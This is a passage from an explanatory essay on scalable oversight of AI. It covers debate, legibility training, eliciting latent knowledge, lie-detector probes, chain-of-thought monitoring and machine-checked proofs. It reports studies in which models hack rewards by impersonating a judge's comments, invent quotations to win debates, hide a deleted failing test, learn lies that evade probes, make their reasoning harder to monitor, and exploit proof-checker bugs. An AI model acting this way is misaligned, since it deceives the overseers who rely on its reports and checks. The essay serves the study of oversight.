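Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but 58% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An overseer who is wrong about two answers in five could not safely approve anything important on that basis. Models gained less consistently, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

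*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as a critic that was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions without a critic, when only the proposer argued and it defended its own solution rather than an assigned one.

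The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models, but in only one of the three pairings that worked on code. Where the critic helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims without checking them. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a debate, a company could test whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

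Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts and did not improve accuracy. This suggests that, for checking finished work of this kind, a full debate may be little better than a single AI reviewer. A further round might still matter in disputes like the one over the payroll program, which the first objection did not settle.

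A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues' collection includes arguments for and against proposed solutions to programming problems. In some, the verdict on the program is correct but the explanation is faulty. The best model identified the error in such explanations 40% of the time and human experts 26% of the time, although the experts often disagreed about what the error was. Most debate experiments score only the verdict, so they could record a success when the judge had believed a false objection to a faulty program. That judge might do much worse on programs where the only objection was false.

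Some researchers also use "debate" for models that discuss a question among themselves until they agree, with no separate judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models that discussed whether answers were correct did no better than the best single model did alone.

### Training against a judge

Debate was meant to be a training method, and its effect during training may differ from its effect on finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, Alice solved a problem and a weaker model judged whether her answer was right. Her reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution before the judge voted, and his reward was the share of votes against her. Alice and Bob were the same model in different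 roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, these comments did not come to dominate her solutions, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%), while a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

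With no length limit, Bob also learned to win almost every debate by writing long criticisms that impressed the judge, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The limits also make it harder to explain a subtle error. Bob was told to admit when Alice was right, but he kept quibbling because he was rewarded more for winning. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped in that case, but not in Elasky and colleagues' tests on finished answers.

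Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections. The results may also depend on each problem having a fixed right answer. A critic of a research plan or policy advice could raise doubts that nobody can settle, and the judge would have less to base a decision on.

Google DeepMind's experiment was research, and no AI developer is publicly known to use debate in production. Some companies may use it without having said so publicly, and some already use AI reviewers, which resemble the first half of a debate.

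### Teaching a model to write for a weaker checker

A developer can also train a model to make its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call an output legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

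The researchers then trained two models in a game. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful role, and for wrong ones that did so when it played a sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the sneaky prover's latest attempts, and then trained the prover again against the improved verifier.

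Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. The researchers had trained it only to convince a small model, so they were surprised that people benefited too. People seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

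The game worked with verifiers trained using roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the smallest of these. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. A user who can check every answer might accept this, but a company in a competitive market may not. The method also needs the correct answers during training, so it does not directly help with questions nobody can answer yet. Developers would have to hope that a model trained on problems with known answers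 still writes clearly on other problems.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learned only to get the right answer, and a translator learned to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee used small, older models on school mathematics and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translation also need not describe how the solver reached its answer, which matters to someone who wants to know how the solver will behave on the next problem, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the solution is right.

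Code is harder for a translator than mathematics because rewriting a program may change what it does, whereas a mathematical solution can be reworded without changing its answer. If the translator only adds an explanation, the explanation may not match the code. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their game to programming, while Elasky and colleagues left the program unchanged and added a critic. A developer could check a readable rewrite by running it and the original on many inputs and comparing the results, but this would miss a difference that appears only on a rare input.

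## Can overseers read what the model knows instead of judging its output?

In debate and legibility training, the overseer still judges text that a model wrote for an audience. An overseer could instead look at how the model arrived at that text. In Zhang's study, the agent that hid its removal of a failing test had noted the removal in its private reasoning. An overseer reading that reasoning could have caught the removal without understanding any of the code.

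Researchers say loosely that a model "knows" something when its internal calculations contain and use the information, even if the output doesn't show it. An overseer who could read this information might learn of faults that no person can see, but only if the model represents them. If a model has learned the wrong rule for leap years and writes a program that uses it, nothing inside the model marks the program as faulty, so even a perfect reading would not reveal the mistake.

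### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor, a learned simulator, takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, such as closing a door or moving a robot arm, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

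Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, so the predicted video shows the diamond in place. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its calculations, although the video does not show it. More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find ways to fool those too.

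The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would first collect simple scenes in which people are sure what happened, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. People would answer questions about these scenes, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and the reporter would be trained to give the same answers. Developers would then use the reporter on scenes that people cannot follow.

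At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. In the simple scenes, people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers and training does not favor either. When a thief has tampered with the camera in a way no person would notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training scenes, the human simulator does better because it copies their mistakes. The same problem arises when people judge outputs directly and a model is trained on their mistaken approval.

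Better training data makes it harder for a human simulator to do well in training but may not rule one out. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. One person secretly exploits the ninth and labels the scene using that knowledge, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered.

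AI assistants could teach people more physics, perhaps through debate or by breaking questions into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would not be enough even if those methods worked perfectly, because training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than anything resembling human science. They also considered ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers, but found that these might fail too.

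The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a method if there is one plausible case in which it fails. Its argument therefore shows that honest answers on easy questions don't guarantee honest answers on hard ones. It doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator, a reporter that says what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. The center later looked for a method that doesn't rely on a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts whether a diamond will look safe, and proposes detecting when the model makes that prediction for unusual internal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are.

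### Probes

Researchers can already look for some kinds of information inside real models. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes in these numbers, usually from one layer. The commonest kind gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

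where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and adjust w and b until the probe separates the two groups. It costs almost nothing to run and could catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

However, a probe will use any difference between its two groups of examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science. But all the lies followed a request to play a fiction game, and all the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise the game.

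Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report a clearer case in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, using a detector that reads text rather than activations. They wanted it to catch models deliberately performing badly, but it had learned which model wrote the text. It caught 89% of cases when the examples came from several models and only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same one.

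Researchers also have to establish that a model is lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. They therefore trained 13 of their own, based on two mid-sized Qwen models. One learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine *je suis allée* and attributed the choice to the user's gender in its written reasoning. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information.

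They tested three detectors that do not read this reasoning. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 50%. "Instructed" lies are those a model tells because it was instructed to.

| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
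| Did-You-Lie probe | activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

The detectors did much worse when the lying came from training, the case that worries overseers more. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak signal may still help an investigator who has other evidence.

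A lie can even use exactly the same words as an honest answer. One benchmark includes models that reply "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes after showing elsewhere that they do know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that the benchmark's standard probe did worse than guessing on these replies when tested on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Given one lie and one honest answer, it rated the honest answer as more deceptive 88% of the time.

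Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure knowledge directly. They chose 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They then wrote the same denial into the model's reply to each, which made it a lie for the first set and honest for the second. Because the wording was the same, it could not explain the average difference in activations between the two sets. That difference separated lies from honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in a fourth. This is some evidence that what a model knows can be read from its activations, but not dependably. Across all the kinds of lie they tested, no detector caught more than 47% of lies when set to flag 1% of honest answers.

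### Sending suspicious answers to a better judge

An imperfect detector could still help a developer decide which answers most need expensive human review. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). Experts label a small set of answers as honest or deceptive, and these labels are used to train a probe. During RLHF, the probe scores every answer. Suspicious answers go to a trusted, expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer whom a good lie can fool.

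The data contained 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one conversation, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked its AI assistant whether anything unusual had happened. Simple rules scored the replies in place of the reviewers, giving an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the preference formula for RLHF, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie only 12% of the time. A model could therefore score highest by telling lies that the probe missed.

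Whether a model with 8 billion parameters learned to lie without being caught by the probe depended on how it was trained. When it tried out its own answers during training and the probe caught less than about 75% of lies, more than 85% of its answers after training were deceptive, and nearly all of those lies evaded the probe. When the probe caught 95% of lies, 8% of answers were deceptive. A strong penalty for departing from the model's earlier, more honest behaviour also kept it honest, even with a weaker probe. When the model learned only from fixed pairs of answers, fewer than 25% of its answers were deceptive, probably because it could not test which lies worked.

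In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI then tested whether larger models would make the problem worse. Larger models might be better at exploiting the cheap reviewer, but their activations might also be easier to read. The team used five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They set the probe to catch between 60% and 99% of lies, and kept roughly the same limit on how much training could change each model.

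With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. They also fell with size in the Qwen models at high detection rates, but the trend was weak or absent when the probe missed many lies. In some settings, larger models learned the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies more accurately, but they had also started out more honest. A rate of 14% is still high. However, to compare all the runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe was almost certain, so the more sensitive setting used in training would probably have flagged some of those lies.

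They also tried rejecting every flagged answer without consulting the trusted reviewer. This worked about as well, with 10–20% undetected lies when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

The trusted reviewer had to read far more answers when the probe's training data did not match the new task. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers. One trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For Qwen, a probe trained on a different set of deceptive conversations flagged at least 43% of honest answers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are lies. To catch 180 of them, the reviewer would have to read about 210 answers with the matching probe, 1,550 with the one trained on simple statements, and 4,400 at Qwen's 43% rate. The researchers could tell that a probe caught 90% of lies because they had labels for the new conversations.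 A developer without such labels would not know where to set the threshold.

Every lie in these experiments contradicted something in the conversation, so a careful reader could have found it. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that text-reading monitors would do better than probes on this material. The study gives good reason to think routing works when the probe is accurate, but it does not test the vault problem, where nothing in the text or video reveals the lie.

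### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can have another model read this text for signs of cheating or deception. Such a monitor usually needs no special training, because its instructions can describe what to look for. Cooney and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to score each transcript from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 8 or higher as lies. Its balanced accuracy on the models trained to lie was 82%, well above the probes'. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning, which made the monitor's task easier.

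OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and could become less effective if developers change how they build models.

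A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of a decision and correctly describes how they led to it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models by putting hints to the answer in some questions and checking whether the models that used a hint mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that such models admit in less than 20% of cases that they relied on a hint. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a sensible argument for an answer the model had reached another way.

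A monitor needs only enough of an explanation to reveal the misbehaviour. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long attack on a computer network without working through the steps in writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated an earlier test on 11 recent models from several developers and again found the reasoning easier to monitor on tasks where the model needs it. If dangerous tasks are difficult, the experiments with hints underestimate how well monitoring would work on them.

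That protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and their ability to control what their reasoning shows. Better initial training and some changes in model design improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both are indirect measures of how hard models are to monitor, but the company expects the written reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

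Tests of finished models gave similar results. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that its Astra model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

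Developers can also damage the method by training against it. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. A developer who wants to keep reading a model's plans therefore has to avoid penalising the model for writing them down.

### Will a detector work where nobody has the answers?

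A detector learns from cases that people can label, but overseers need it most for cases that they can't. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a detector would still work on those cases, because a model that makes predictions already has to represent what happened, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. The probe in SOLiD is also far too simple to work out what a person would believe. However, a language model learns from human writing and may already represent what people would believe. If it does, even a simple probe could pick up those beliefs instead of the truth.

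Lie detection may get easier as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on instructed lies in 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They found that all of the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but they did not test whether this holds for trained lies, on which detector performance collapsed.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on some kinds of lie work on others. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including models that flattered users, denied their abilities or played chess badly on purpose. They then trained models to answer "did you lie?" on half of the kinds and tested them on the rest. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, detection rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached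 only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. More varied training data did not help. A detector trained on one sort of denied ability did transfer to deliberately bad chess, but detectors mostly transferred between lies that looked similar.

The labels may be part of the reason the detectors transfer poorly. A second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the models may not have had access to the real cause of their answers, agreed with a user by reflex, or changed their beliefs while playing a role. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise flattery or role-play rather than lying. Cleaner labels might therefore produce detectors that transfer better.

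Cooney and colleagues describe a further difficulty as circular, and cleaner labels would not solve it. To show that a test case is a lie, researchers need some other way to find out what the model believes, such as reading its written reasoning. Their tests can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect, so a good score provides little evidence about lies that nobody can detect.

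As with an AI reviewer, an alarm from a probe is easier to use than the absence of one, because an engineer can look for the fault. If the probe raises no alarm, the program may be sound, or the probe may have learned to predict what a reviewer would think. Approving the program because there was no alarm would rely on the transfer that researchers have not established.

One way to get more reliable labels is to replace human answers with experiments on the model. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an oversight model to predict the results of about 100,000 different test programs, each run on thousands of inputs. One program gives a model the same tasks with and without a notice that they are part of a safety test, and measures whether its work gets worse. Running the program supplies the label, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. In this example,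 however, another language model rates the work. The label correctly records that rating, but the rating may be wrong if the work is too hard for the rater to judge.

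## Can a machine-checked proof replace understanding?

Tests, AI reviewers and lie detectors can all miss faults, and an overseer who relies on them has to estimate how often they do. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It gives stronger assurance for claims that people can state in exact mathematical language, because it can establish that a claim is true even if nobody has read the proof.

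### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a mathematics paper would leave for a trained reader to fill in. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the claim in the checker's language: for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2j for some whole number j. The proof gives k + m as the value of j and names the rule of arithmetic that turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m). The checker confirms that the rule exists and gives this result. It would reject a proof that gave k × m as the value of j, because no rule turns 2k + 2m into 2km.

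Most AI systems for mathematics use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Writing out every step by hand would take far too long, so people and models give Lean short instructions, such as "simplify this expression", and Lean expands them into a full proof. The software that does this is large and may contain mistakes, but they do little harm because Lean accepts a full proof only if it passes a check by a much smaller program called the kernel.

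People can check a proof without understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze proved a difficult theorem but still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections and simplifying it along the way.

### What a reader still has to trust

A reader who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it trusts the kernel, along with the compiler and the computer that run it. The reader also trusts the axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. An author can add others, and adding "0 = 1" would make it possible to prove anything. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wrote that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean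 can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can at least see what an author has added.

The reader also has to trust that the formal statement means what the author says. The kernel cannot check this, because it receives only the formal statement, not the author's English. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how small a mistake can be. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this false statement as a statement but reject every attempt to prove it.

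A mistake that makes a claim too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it for even numbers from 6 upwards. His version subtracts the target from the sum of the two primes and requires the result to be zero. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore count as a solution for 20, and for every larger target too. Six different checks by proof checkers accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated claim is true. But among the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined, 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6.

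Anyone who tried the statement on the number 20 would have seen the problem. An overseer who can't follow a proof can still test its statement on small cases, which takes much less mathematics. This check is harder when the statement is about objects too complicated for small examples.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, the manuscripts covered 372 families of results, and OpenAI named no human authors. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error.

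Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI model wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. He counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. Lean has therefore checked the corollary, and readers still have to read the written proof to know whether Lech's conjecture is true. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the code was complete.

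A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are a kind of algebraic structure. The essential definitions fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most unusual groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Karazoupis' version of Goldbach's conjecture shows why this reasoning doesn't work for every theorem.

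Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so few mathematicians could repeat the check at home.

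Buzzard next asks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof and keep working, and a careless or dishonest author could leave one in. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* how a tool called Comparator makes this easier to check. Someone other than the solver writes a challenge file with the statement and gaps for the proof. In a simple example, the challenge is to supply a number and prove that it is larger than 37, and the solver gives 38. Comparator checks the solution against the challenge, so a model can't swap the claim for an easier one unnoticed.

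The last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard says that nobody has yet worked through all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he has no reason to expect any of the tests to fail. If the answers are satisfactory, the theorem is proved, even if nobody has read the proof.

### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture, which is almost a century old, says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted even though it was invalid.

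In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of the input for one unusual kind of definition, and an invalid expression placed there could make it accept a contradiction. Once a checker accepts a contradiction, a proof of anything can follow. Suppose it accepts both "P is true" and "P is false". Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But P is false, so Q must be true. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because it required sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the software that normally prepares it.

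Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Lean's developers recommend such checkers because a false proof would have to get past both programs. Nanoda examined the part that the kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs by hiding from the kernel an invalid expression of a kind that this version of nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

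Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the case to question the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find it won't start. Two days later de Moura had several examples. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one he found. These examples answer Paulson only in part, because they were deliberate attacks rather than false theorems that someone had tried to publish.

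The release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe three more ways to derive a contradiction, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught the attacks based on one of them but accepted a false proof based on another. The third overflowed a counter in Lean's memory management, so it could not affect checkers built on different software.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. One checker, lean4lean, derives directly from Lean's official kernel and, according to Lean's own description, probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. It did share the bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

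Lean's developers have since tried to rule out such bugs by proving that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean gained four additional checkers in October, including con-leche. Claude models, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that standard set theory is free of contradictions. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause it to accept a false proof. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would now probably have to exploit similar bugs in two unrelated compilers.

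Size may be a more immediate difficulty. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But some projects already exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far. External checkers have handled a proof of about 17 million lines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers, and published the proof in Lean. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians who rushed to check it used con-leche.

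Models trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts have an incentive to look for bugs in Lean, just as coding agents have an incentive to tamper with tests. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether it will happen, and one side argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. A company that uses Lean to train models could reduce the risk by rewarding only proofs that several up-to-date checkers accept.

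### A written proof that Lean did not check

A machine-checked result usually reaches readers as a paper for people and code for Lean, and Lean checks only the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give a simple example of how the proofs in the two can differ. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof. A reader told only that "the proof checks in Lean" might then have trusted the incorrect version.

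They argue that the same has happened on a much larger scale. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a smooth flow with a smooth external force can break down within a finite time. Mathematicians expected the version without such a force to be much harder. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, and translating the result into Lean took another 17 hours. The release consisted of a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines.

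Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the manuscript with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript limits the size of the first m derivatives of one function, using the size of another function and its first m + 4 derivatives. The matching Lean result is weaker because it requires the first m + 5 derivatives. Elsewhere, the manuscript and the code give different limits on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

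They accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. They argue that the Lean proof provides no evidence either way about the manuscript's own argument. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a great deal to a mathematician who reads the manuscript to learn a method or uses Lemma 8.6 unchanged in another proof.

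Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve. This doesn't rule out a good translation of a particular text. OpenAI's own model found the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes when the researchers asked it to look for one there. An author could run such a comparison on every lemma before publishing, and correct the manuscript or mark the places where the code differs from it. People would still have to confirm what the model found, which Bastounis and colleagues describe as delicate and very slow work.

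### What an unread proof is worth

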